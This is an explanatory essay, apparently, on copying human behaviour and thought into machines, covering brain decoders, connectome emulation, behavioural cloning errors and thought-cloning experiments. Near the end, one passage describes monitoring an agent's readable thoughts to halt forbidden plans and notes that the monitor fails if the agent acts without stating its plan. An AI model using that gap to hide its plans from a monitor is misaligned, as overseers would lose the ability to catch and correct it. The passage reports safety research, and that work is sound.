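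Such a decoder can recover the gist of what a person is hearing and, to some extent, of language she is imagining. Gist is hard to score, and *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) points out that a strong language model can produce convincing text even without using the brain signal. A fair test has to compare the decoder's results on real scans with its results on scrambled or mismatched ones. This matters especially for person fidelity, because the likely sentences a decoder uses to fill gaps reflect what people in general would think.

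Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. It can follow changes within thousandths of a second, though it locates them less precisely. Researchers at Meta used it in 2025 to reconstruct sentences that volunteers were typing, but with many more errors than the best implants make. They recovered only typing, because the volunteers had just read and memorised the sentences rather than composing them.

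Electrodes inside the brain give much cleaner signals, and surgeons implant them in people who have a medical reason to accept the risk. In a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2026, a man with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute by imagining that he was tapping keys on an ordinary keyboard. Only 1.6 percent of the words were wrong, according to Live in the Future. He typed at about 81 percent of the speed of able-bodied people his age using a smartphone. At one bit per character, that is less than 2 bits a second, so a keyboard is still the better recording device for most people. The implant also recovered only text that he meant to write.

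Decoding inner speech would come closer to recording thought. A decoder published in *Cell* in 2025 does this using signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In *An inner-speech decoder reveals some mental privacy issues*, a researcher suggests that the decoder's main limitation may be the number and precision of its electrodes, and that other areas of the brain may represent inner speech more strongly. Better hardware could therefore improve the results, but it would still recover only thinking in words, which is a minority of most people's experience if Hurlburt's samples are typical.

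A decoder also has to distinguish words that someone intends to say from words that she is reading silently, is holding back or has been reminded of. Jiang argues that decoded activity counts as communication only once the person has recognized and confirmed it as hers. That rule is sensible for a speaking aid, but it could leave out thoughts that a copy of a mind needs, such as a diagnosis that a radiologist considered and rejected. A decoder that included such thoughts but could not tell a rejected diagnosis from an accepted one would give the copy beliefs she never held.

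Strasser, in *Read-Only Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI) will have little use*, doubts that decoders can get much beyond what people can already express. To train a decoder, researchers need examples of brain activity labelled with the correct answer. Labels are easy to get for the word "cat" or a middle C, which a person can say or hum. They are much harder to get for the sound of an imagined orchestra, because the person cannot reproduce it accurately enough to provide a reliable label. This difficulty applies to any decoder that has to turn brain activity into output that can be checked. A model could avoid it by learning patterns in brain activity without labels, but then nobody would know which thoughts the patterns stood for.

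### Training on brain recordings

A few projects have put brain recordings directly into language models. In *fMRI-LM* (2025), a program converts brain scans into tokens, units that a language model can process in the same way as words. A pretrained model then learns to predict these tokens together with text. Scans rarely come with descriptions, so the developers generated them from measurable features of the images. The model did well on a range of tests of scan interpretation. But the generated descriptions only cover patterns in the signal, so they don't train the model on what the person was thinking.

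Xie and Alanwar cite 2026 work by Mingqing Xiao, Kai Du and Zhouchen Lin in which fMRI signals improved a language model's reasoning. This may mean that brain activity contains something useful about human reasoning that text does not, but better performance cannot show that the model now reasons as the people in the scanner did.

*An fMRI dataset of verbalized spontaneous thought with annotated transcripts* may be the closest thing to a joint record of thoughts and brain activity. In it, 118 people lay in a scanner for 10 minutes each and said whatever came into their minds. The researchers matched every word to the scan taken at that moment and added questionnaires on personality, mental health and cognitive abilities. A model could learn from these data how brain activity changes when people in general move from one thought to another. But at 10 bits a second, 10 minutes of talk gives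 only about 6,000 bits about each individual, a sixth of what the interview provides. The scans add a great deal of data, but researchers can interpret it only through the spoken words.

### Copying the brain instead

Brain emulation would copy the brain itself, so it would not be limited to what a person's behaviour reveals. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail, so it aims for process fidelity. If memories are stored in synapses, an emulation could also preserve ones the person never mentioned.

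To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The resulting map, a connectome, shows which neurons connect, but it mostly leaves out the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers need recordings from a living brain to fill this gap, and they rarely have both a connectome and recordings from the same animal. No one has yet recorded every impulse from at least 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

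Zanichelli and colleagues found that progress depends heavily on the size of the animal:

- In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, researchers have about ten connectomes and have recorded about half of the neurons at once. Simulated worms reproduce some basic behaviours.
- In larval zebrafish, they have recorded about 80 percent of the brain, though too slowly to catch individual impulses. They have imaged whole brains and are still checking the traced wiring.
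- In adult fruit flies, they have complete connectomes, and models based on them predict how neurons respond during feeding and grooming.
- In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons.
- In humans, the largest piece is also about a cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 identified cells, and researchers had fully checked 104 of the neurons.

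The boldest claims are about the fly. In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body that could walk, feed and groom itself. The model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that each simulated neuron added up incoming signals and fired when they reached a threshold. When the virtual fly touched food or got dust on its antennae, the program stimulated the corresponding sensory neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, it passed the activity of a few output neurons to the body. Some of these neurons controlled turning, one controlled forward speed and one extended the mouthparts.

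The brain model's wiring came from a real fly, which is much more information about a fly's brain than a model trained on videos of flies would have. But other software translated the brain model's commands, such as "turn" or "speed up", into leg movements, so a lifelike walk is little evidence that the brain model was right. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* also noted that the brain model came from a paper published in 2024, and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain model to the body.

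In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated how easily behaviour can mislead us about the underlying brain. They connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The trained network compensated for the wrong brain, so the simulated fly walked very much like a real one even though worms have no legs and the worm's wiring had nothing to do with walking.

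The release of a new connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system set off a wave of online videos in which virtual flies seemed to play video games. The connectome has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the virtual flies whose code he could find. Most did not simulate the full path from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, had trained too heavily on a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

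Mapping the connections in a brain is getting cheaper. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and a 2023 estimate put the cost of proofreading alone for its connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now considers a full map possible in about five years for $100 million. Tissue can now be swollen until its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes, individual neurons can be labelled with colours, and tracing software has improved. The paper expects the first human brain to run on a computer within decades rather than years. Recording living brains is improving more slowly, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They think researchers will have to learn from small animals how wiring and molecules determine what neurons do, and then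 use that knowledge to infer what a person's neurons do from the preserved brain.

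## Copying actions: behavioural cloning and its errors

Nobody can yet copy a human brain, so developers who want a machine to act like a person mostly train it on recordings of what people do. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, works well while the machine stays in situations like the recorded ones. But once the machine acts for itself, its mistakes can take it into situations that nobody recorded.

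### Predicting the next action

A demonstration is a list of pairs, each containing an observation x and the action a that the person took. The model's policy π gives every available action a probability π(a | x). Training minimizes −log π(a | x), the same penalty used to train language models, summed over every step of every demonstration. For one demonstration, the sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would make all the person's choices, given the same observations.

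*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) dates the method to 1964. The classic example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes training the first version without a human demonstrator, on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The trained network drove the van at half a metre a second along a 400-metre path through a wood.

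A later version learned from a human driver. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network to produce the driver's current steering direction from a 960-pixel camera image. The network had fewer than 5,000 connections. After training for roughly five minutes while someone drove at about 4 miles an hour, it could steer the van at 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. Separately trained networks steered along a dirt road, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time.

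However, the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of steering back after drifting off. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be out of position. He calculated the correct steering for each one by assuming that the driver would head for the same point on the road as in the original image.

This made the network a better driver, but the recoveries it learned came from Pomerleau's formula. If a nervous driver jerked the wheel whenever she drifted, a network trained this way on her driving would still return smoothly to the centre. The formula was possible because roads have a simple geometry. There is no similar way to calculate how a particular radiologist would correct a report that had started badly.

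### How small errors add up

Suppose a clone disagrees with the demonstrator at a fraction e of the steps when tested on situations recorded from the demonstrator. The task has T steps, and a bad step adds a loss of at most 1. In the worst case, the first wrong action takes the clone somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it incurs the full loss at every step from then on. The first mistake could happen at any of T steps, with a chance of at most e at each, and it can spoil at most T steps, so the expected extra loss is at most T × e × T, or T²e. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that cloning has a bound of this kind, which grows with the square of the task's length.

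With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 points. If each mistake lost one point and did no further harm, the clone would lose only 0.1 points on average. The bound is somewhat pessimistic even for a clone that never recovers from a mistake. About 9.5 percent of its runs would contain a mistake, and many of those mistakes would come late, so it would lose about 4.9 points on average. But its losses do grow faster than the length of the task. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40, while the average loss from mistakes that do no further harm rises only to 0.2.

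Many tasks are more forgiving. Suppose the demonstrator could take over after any wrong action and lose at most u points in getting back on course. The clone would then lose at most uTe points more than the demonstrator, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). With u = 3, the clone in the example would lose at most 0.3 extra points. But e here is the error rate in the situations that the clone itself gets into, and recordings of a demonstrator who stays out of trouble provide no way to measure or reduce that rate.

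Ross and colleagues saw this when they cloned a person steering a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space. Training the clone on more laps of expert driving did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. They found the same with Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its clone sometimes got stuck against one, because no demonstration began from that position.

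### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A developer first trains a clone on ordinary demonstrations and lets it act. The demonstrator then labels each situation the clone reached with what she would have done there. The developer adds these labels to the original data, trains a new clone on the combined data and repeats the process, keeping whichever clone does best. In early rounds the demonstrator can also take the controls part of the time, so that a bad clone does not fill the dataset with hopeless situations.

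On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds the clone never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage was about 4,200 units long, the best version covered 3,030 on average. It had learned to get unstuck after running into obstacles in earlier rounds.

The benefit was smaller in a test on handwriting, in which a program read words one letter at a time, using both the letter itself and its guess at the previous one. The program identified 83.6 percent of the letters correctly with ordinary training and 85.5 percent with DAgger. An earlier mistake did limited damage because the previous guess was only a small part of the program's input.

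To work as intended, DAgger needs the person being copied to label the situations the clone gets into. Suppose a radiologist's clone starts a report with "There is a mass in the left lung" when she sees no mass. To label this situation, she has to say how she would continue after a sentence she would not have written. She would probably delete it, but the clone may have no way to delete anything. Every new clone also makes new mistakes, so she has to label more situations each round, and in DAgger's theoretical analysis the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

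A colleague could label the reports if she is too busy, has changed her mind about the project or has died. The clone might become just as competent, but it would recover from mistakes the way the colleague does. Even if she does all the labelling herself, her judgement may shift over the months it takes, and the clone would then combine her earlier habits with her later ones.

### When long tasks carry no extra penalty

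Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that whether plain cloning suits long tasks depends on how developers train the clone and what they assume about the demonstrator. Many researchers had concluded from the T² result that it was unsuited to such tasks.

Foster and colleagues analyse whole runs instead of single steps. If the demonstrator is consistent, a clone that has not yet disagreed with her is still on a path she could have taken. Its average shortfall relative to her is therefore at most the chance that it disagrees with her at some point, multiplied by R, the most a run can be worth. The older analysis has a similar product, but in it the chance of a disagreement can grow with the number of steps. Foster and colleagues find that training with the logarithmic penalty avoids this. Because the penalty adds up over a whole demonstration, a longer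 demonstration also provides more evidence about the rule the clone has to learn.

With n demonstrations, the extra cost is provably at most 8R × log(2N/δ) / n, where N is the number of different policies the model could represent and δ is the small chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps, T, does not appear in the formula. If a certain number of 100-step demonstrations guarantees that the clone goes wrong in at most 10 percent of runs, the same number of 1,000-step demonstrations gives the same guarantee. The error rate per step would then be about 0.0001 instead of 0.001.

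The result holds under these conditions:

- the model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly;
- the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation;
- the model uses one rule for the whole task instead of learning a separate rule for each step, so that N does not grow with T;
- the most a run can be worth stays the same however long it is.

If each step is worth up to one point, the last condition no longer holds and the possible loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T².

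People do not meet the second condition. Radiologists who judged the same mammograms twice, for example, did not always reach the same judgment. When Foster and colleagues extend their analysis to demonstrators who vary, the disadvantage of long tasks partly returns. If every step is worth points, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², unless single choices rarely matter much. Even when the value of a run is fixed, errors shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so cutting them tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

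The first condition is also hard to check when the demonstrator is a person. If the model can only approximate that person, the error in the approximation may be multiplied by the length of the task, as in the older theory. Foster and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using neural networks as demonstrators and giving each clone the same kind of network. The clones did not get noticeably worse on longer tasks with a simulated walker and an Atari game. In a third task, closing a series of open brackets in the right order, the clone did worse as the sequences got longer, apparently because the rule itself became more complicated.

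The theory is somewhat encouraging for copying people. If the model can represent the demonstrator, then with enough demonstrations the clone's whole runs become statistically close to hers, even if she is inconsistent. This is a form of person fidelity, but it covers only the kinds of task she was recorded doing.

Foster and colleagues also describe a case where DAgger has a large advantage over cloning. The expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake in it is easy to correct with the second move. A learner that can ask the expert for help soon learns the correction, so it never needs to master the first move. It performs as well as the expert without copying her, which is enough if the aim is competence.

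### Cues that stop working

A clone can predict a person's actions from the wrong evidence. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and it is also known as causal confusion. In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A model that cannot see the dashboard has to learn about pedestrians and drives better.

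ALVINN made a similar mistake. On a dirt road with blurred edges and a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When Pomerleau ran it in the opposite direction, the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side.

Clones are especially prone to relying on the person's previous action as a cue. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for a minute while a recorder logs ten decisions a second. Repeating the previous action is right for 599 of the 600 decisions and wrong only when the light turns green. A clone that follows this rule has an error rate below 0.002 but never drives off. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion. Recordings of computer work contain many such cues because the screen shows the results of what the user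 has just done.

Standard tests can miss the problem entirely. In a driving simulation that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, only one of two clones had access to the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen human driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
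| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The clone with more information predicted people's actions better but drove worse. A developer who compared the two clones only on their predictions would have picked the worse driver.

More demonstrations sometimes help with this, but not reliably. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to what clones could see in several simple control tasks and games. Some clones then needed far more data to catch up, and others never did. To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets and kept the one that scored best. In two control tasks, this closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. They also asked an expert which action was right when the subsets disagreed, which helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games.

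Researchers can also record something about how the person made her choice. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze to discourage a clone from relying on irrelevant parts of an image. For example, a driver who never glances at the brake light is probably not using it to decide when to brake. *GABRIL* also improved an existing method that hides whole objects at random during training. Gaze data brings the clone a little closer to process fidelity, but people also look at things out of habit and use things they see in their peripheral vision.

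### What the demonstrator knew

The recording may also leave out something the demonstrator relied on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of her, but not told where the prize was, learns that she opens each box half the time and that the box she opens always contains the prize.

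When the model acts for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the prize was always in the chosen box in the recordings. The real chance is one half. The expert knew where the prize was, so her choice was evidence of its location, but the model's random choice is not. More recordings would not correct the error, because they would show the same pattern.

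In a longer version, a player chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which machine is best and chooses it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model, which has no information about which machine is best, starts with machine 3 and wins nothing. Compared with any other machine, machine 3 should now look a third as likely to be the best as it did before. But an expert would be six times more likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best. If the model treats its own choice as an expert's, it will judge machine 3 twice as likely as before, compared with any other machine, and so assign it a higher probability of being the best after a loss.

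Ortega and colleagues ran this version three times for 20 rounds each, and the model got stuck on a bad machine in two of the runs. When they made the model learn only from the payouts and not treat its own choices as evidence, it found the best machine in all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains their results.

Language models can make the same mistake, because each word they write becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. For example, a model that writes X-ray reports without access to the patient's history may guess "pneumonia". In the reports it was trained on, people who wrote that word had usually heard about a fever or a cough, so the model may write the rest of the report as if the patient's history mentioned one.

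Neither a larger model nor more recordings of the same kind would remove this bias. One solution is to record what the demonstrator knew, for instance by including the patient's notes with each image. Ortega and colleagues also describe training in which the model makes its own choices while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what she would do. This resembles DAgger, but the reason for it is different. A clone that predicted an expert's actions perfectly would gain little from DAgger if nothing were hidden, but it would need her help if some facts were. In 2021, learning to act from recordings alone when facts were hidden was still an open problem.

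The effect is small if the situation soon reveals what the expert knew. A driver may know where she is going when the clone does not, but both can see the bend ahead. But a therapist may rely on things a client told her years ago, and a transcript of one session could leave most of them out.

### Blending people and strategies

At a fork in the road, the first version of ALVINN sometimes produced two very different steering directions, one for each branch. Following either one consistently would have been fine, but the network's choice could switch back and forth between them, so the van followed neither road accurately.

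When demonstrators act differently in the same situation, the model's behaviour depends partly on the penalty used in training. Suppose half of them steer 30 degrees left around a tree and half steer 30 degrees right. A model that produces one steering angle and minimizes the squared error will output the average and steer straight into the tree. A model trained with the logarithmic penalty can give each direction a probability of one half, so it avoids the tree as long as it keeps to one direction on the way.

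When the training data mixes several people's decisions without labels, however, the logarithmic penalty trains a model to match the group's proportions rather than any one person's choices. If one radiologist recommends a follow-up scan for every small nodule and another never does, a model trained on equal numbers of their unsigned reports learns to recommend follow-up half the time. If it decides independently for each of ten patients, the chance that all ten decisions match those of either radiologist is about 1 in 500. More unsigned reports would only bring the model's follow-up rate closer to one half.

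A model that can see its earlier decisions may do better. If it has recommended follow-up for the first patient, it can infer from the recordings that the same author would recommend it for the second. The same kind of inference misled the model at the slot machines, but it is harmless here because it concerns the author's style rather than a fact about the world. The model then behaves like one of the two radiologists throughout a session, though which one is random.

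Labelling each report with its author solves most of this, provided there are enough reports from each person. The labels don't help when one person has several strategies. A radiologist might read more cautiously after missing a tumour, and the clone will average over her cautious and confident weeks unless the record shows which weeks were which. Blending can also be useful when many people make different mistakes, because the most common action may be better than any one person's. A developer who only wants competence may therefore prefer not to separate the people.

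### How far more data goes

If words count as actions, pretrained language models are by far the largest systems built by behavioural cloning, and their success is a good reason not to treat the T² bound as a forecast. At an error rate of 0.001 per word, a 5,000-word text would almost certainly contain a mistake, and in the worst case everything after it would be nonsense. Yet chatbots regularly write coherent texts of that length. Many wrong words do little damage, and human writing contains many digressions and corrections that show how to continue after a poor sentence. Most chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, so cloning is only part of the reason their texts are coherent.

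There is no archive of people steering, gripping and clicking comparable to the archive of their writing, which is why Meta wanted to record its own employees at work. For such tasks, the variety of the recordings may matter more than their total length. Twenty more laps by an expert taught the kart clone almost nothing, but twenty laps by clumsy drivers would have included some near falls and recoveries. A large and varied group of people will get into and recover from far more kinds of trouble than one careful expert. But that variety also makes blending worse, and a developer copying one person cannot add other people's recoveries to the training data without making the copy less like that person.

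Reinforcement learning can let a clone learn from its own mistakes without taking up the demonstrator's time. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the clones received only a total score at the end of each trial run. Clones that relied on the wrong cues scored badly, which was enough to show which cues to ignore. The recordings alone had not shown this, because good and bad cues both predicted the expert's actions.

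Pong has a score of this kind, and a developer can devise one for completing an online form. Such a score rewards any action that completes the task well, including actions the demonstrator would never take. To reward person fidelity instead, the score would have to measure how closely each action matches what she would have done in that situation. For situations outside the record, only she can say what she would have done, and even her answer is a prediction.

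Most of these results come from experiments with games, simulations and small networks. The kart clone was a linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel image. A large pretrained model has already learned that brake lights do not cause braking and that people who run into a wall should back up, so it may need far fewer demonstrations to avoid such mistakes. General knowledge helps less with a demonstrator's private information or her own way of recovering from errors, because other people's behaviour reveals little about either.

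## Copying thoughts together with actions

A demonstrator who says what she is thinking can provide some information that a recording of her actions leaves out, such as her current goal or a fact she knows and the clone does not. A developer can then train a model to predict her thoughts as well as her actions. But such recordings are scarce, and in the best-known test of the method the thoughts came from a computer program instead of a person.

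### Paying people to write down their thoughts

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, offered to pay people to write text adventures along with the thinking behind them, in what it called the Visible Thoughts Project. In a text adventure, a player types what her character does and a "dungeon master" writes what happens next. MIRI wanted the dungeon master's thoughts written out before each passage.

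In MIRI's example, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. Before writing the comment that the student's roommate makes about it, the author notes that the shout came from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who is about to attack a zombie, and that the roommate recognizes Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes Morven isn't going to set the academy on fire. Other notes are about storytelling, such as what the player is probably wondering.

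Each adventure, or run, was to have about 1,000 steps, with an average of 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story per step. MIRI estimated that a run would take a skilled author two months. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs, and another $1 million to anyone who could show they could produce 100 more. Those 100 runs would have contained about 30 million words.

MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to produce such thoughts would make the model easier to understand. It might also make the model more capable, but that was not the goal. MIRI planned to train one mode of the model to predict the next thought from the story so far, and another to predict the next passage from the story and the thought. If this worked, an untrained observer could read the thoughts and tell where the story was heading, and changing a thought would change the story correspondingly.

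One reader of the announcement objected that the model could predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms. It might write "Morven is fighting a zombie" because people who write such runs tend to make notes like that, and write the roommate's line because characters in such stories tend to talk that way. The notes would then be no evidence of how the model composed the line. MIRI's design partly answers this objection by putting the thought before the passage, so the model predicts the passage from text that includes the thought. The model could still ignore the thought, so a good test is to change it and see whether the story changes. Passing that test would show only that the story depends on the thoughts, and the model may still have produced the thoughts in a way that no author would.

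Two people wrote MIRI's sample by taking turns, so whoever wrote a thought never wrote the passage that followed it. This exposed any thought that was too vague to write from, which helps when training a model to write stories that follow from its notes. But it reduces process fidelity, because the thoughts do not record the thinking of the person who wrote the passage.

By January 2022, one team had delivered the first partial run that met MIRI's standard, earning $5,320 for 266 steps. MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes in March 2023, paid $10 a step for new runs after that, and shut the project down in May 2024. Its shutdown notice doesn't include the number of completed runs or any results from the planned training. The original offer may have been too low, since $20,000 for 300,000 words is less than 7 cents a word.

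### Two generators

Hu and Clune divide the work much as MIRI planned to. In a Thought Cloning dataset, each demonstration starts with a mission stated in words, and each step has an observation, a thought and an action. One network, the Thought Generator, receives the mission, all observations so far and all earlier thoughts, and writes the next thought. A second network, the Action Generator, receives the mission, the observations and the current thought, and chooses an action, so earlier thoughts can influence the action only through the current one.

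The training penalty at each step has a part for the thought and a part for the action:

α × (−log of the probability of the recorded thought) + (−log of the probability of the recorded action)

The weight α sets how much the thoughts count, and Hu and Clune set it to 2. If the agent gives the recorded thought a probability of 0.5 and the recorded action a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.61. Raising the probability of the thought to 0.8 would reduce the penalty to 0.67. If α were zero, only the actions would have to match, and the agent could pass anything from the first network to the second.

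During training, the Action Generator can use either the recorded thought or the one the Thought Generator has just written. Hu and Clune at first always used the recorded thought. Their agent did well in training but often failed when it had to rely on its own thoughts, because it had never encountered a wrong one. In one test it generated a mistaken plan to pick up a blue box at step 53 and repeated that plan until the trial ended at step 2,880. The kart clone fell off the track because of the same weakness in unfamiliar situations, but here the agent's own thoughts had partly created the unfamiliar situation.

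Switching abruptly from recorded thoughts to generated ones was no better, and the agent produced nonsense such as "pickup door door". Hu and Clune solved the problem by starting with only recorded thoughts and gradually reducing their share to zero. The final agent still had some wrong thoughts but could drop them and try something else. However, the observations still came from the recorded demonstrations, so the agent practised acting on its own imperfect thoughts but not getting out of places that no demonstration had reached.

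### A solver's thoughts

The experiment took place in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. A typical mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven squares in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view, so it has to explore.

BabyAI comes with a hand-coded program that can solve any of these missions. Hu and Clune had it produce one million demonstrations and used fixed rules to translate its internal states into short English phrases. For example, when the program's goal was to go through a red door and look around, the thought was "open red door to explore". To imitate the noise in real recordings, they gave each step a 1 percent chance of being followed by a random thought and a few random actions.

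Hu and Clune compared the Thought Cloning agent with two main alternatives. One was an ordinary behavioural clone that learned from the actions alone. The other had the same two networks as the Thought Cloning agent but no penalty for its thoughts, so training could shape the numbers passed from the first network to the second in any way that helped predict actions. They also gave the ordinary clone a larger network and twice as many demonstrations, in case size or data explained the difference.

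| Agent | Size (millions of weights) | Missions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 | 96.2% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network and twice the data | 83.9 | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning networks without training on thoughts | 82.5 | 65.5% |

The thoughts roughly halved the failure rate, from 7.3 percent for the best ordinary clone to 3.8 percent. The more dramatic 65.5 percent figure is weaker evidence because that agent's results varied widely between training runs. It also did far worse than an ordinary clone a quarter of its size, so the two-network design is probably hard to train without the thoughts.

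Thought Cloning's advantage over behavioural cloning grew as missions became less like the training data. Training missions took the solver about 84 steps on average. Hu and Clune also tested the agents on longer missions, the longest of which took more than 425 steps and had less than a 6 in 100,000 chance of appearing in training. When they replaced the Thought Cloning agent's thoughts with the solver's, it succeeded almost every time even on the hardest missions, so it could carry out good plans in unfamiliar surroundings even when it could not come up with them itself.

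Training on thoughts as well as actions probably helps because the same actions can serve different goals. A demonstrator walking towards a red door may want to go through it or pick up the key beside it. A clone trained only on actions has to guess which, while one also trained on thoughts learns from examples that state the goal.

Readable thoughts also allowed a simple safeguard. The agent nearly always stated an action such as picking something up in its thoughts before doing it, even on unfamiliar missions, so Hu and Clune halted it whenever a thought contained a forbidden plan. They forbade touching red items in one test, picking up balls in another, and picking up the object the mission asked for in a third. The safeguard prevented almost all violations without any retraining, even in the third test, where the agent had learned to do what was now forbidden. But these thoughts were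 short phrases built by fixed rules, so a forbidden plan was easy to spot. Natural speech would be harder to screen, and the safeguard would fail if an agent acted without first stating its plan.

Although Hu and Clune's subtitle refers to "imitating human thinking", the experiment used no human thoughts. Hu and Clune openly say that the data are synthetic and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The solver's thoughts were available at every step, and each stated the goal that had actually produced the action. People thinking aloud give a less complete record, and many trials in the experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues contained no relevant speech. The BabyAI result is therefore best read as an estimate of how much thoughts can help when the record of them is nearly perfect, and human recordings would probably help less.

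### Recordings of real speech

Hu and Clune hoped others would apply their method to the millions of hours of online video in which people talk while they do things, such as play Minecraft. A remark like "I need to gather wood to build a shelter before nightfall" would go with walking to a tree and chopping it. They expected filters could remove most of the chatter, such as requests to subscribe to the channel.

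The closest later work is *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a game-playing model trained on recordings of people thinking aloud as they played. Its developers asked for thoughts at three or more key moments a minute, so 20 seconds of play could have only one thought attached. The original recordings could have trained the model to infer an action from the change it had caused on the screen instead of deciding what to do. To avoid this, the developers realigned the recordings and moved each thought to just before the later action that best matched its meaning.

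Moving a remark to just before the next action makes the data more useful for training, but it can also turn an explanation into a plan. Suppose a player jumps over a gap by reflex and then says "you have to jump these". If the developers move her remark to just before the next gap, the model learns that the thought came first and led to the jump. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) used the opposite rule for students working with tutoring software, linking each remark to the action just before it. Both rules are sensible for their purpose, but they would produce different demonstrations from the same recording. In the student data, an action had no remark attached if the student said nothing before the next one.

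The most direct way to measure how much real speech adds would be to train two agents on the same human recordings, one with the speech and one without, and compare them as Hu and Clune did. A dataset released in October 2026 could support a small version of this experiment. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), 64 people thought aloud while playing games from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. The dataset pairs their speech with 136,876 actions and includes 250 runs by AI agents on the same games.

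Hu and Clune's million demonstrations contained about 88 million steps, more than 600 times as many as the new dataset. A developer using the new dataset would therefore need to start from a model already pretrained extensively on games and speech. All 144 human recordings show successful attempts. They include the false starts and changes of mind that a clone needs in its training data, but not what people think when they never find the answer.

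### What chatbot users were thinking

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs people's thoughts with their chatbot conversations. Participants used a chatbot for two tasks of their own choosing, with up to ten minutes for each. As they chatted, they wrote notes, hidden from the chatbot, on why they sent messages and how they reacted to the replies. The dataset has 1,058 users, 2,155 conversations and 10,174 thoughts.

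In one conversation, a user asks what looks like an ordinary question about preparing for a trip, but her notes show that she is nervous because she has little experience of travelling abroad. She then finds the chatbot's checklist too generic for someone going to a conference, but her next message only asks for a more structured breakdown.

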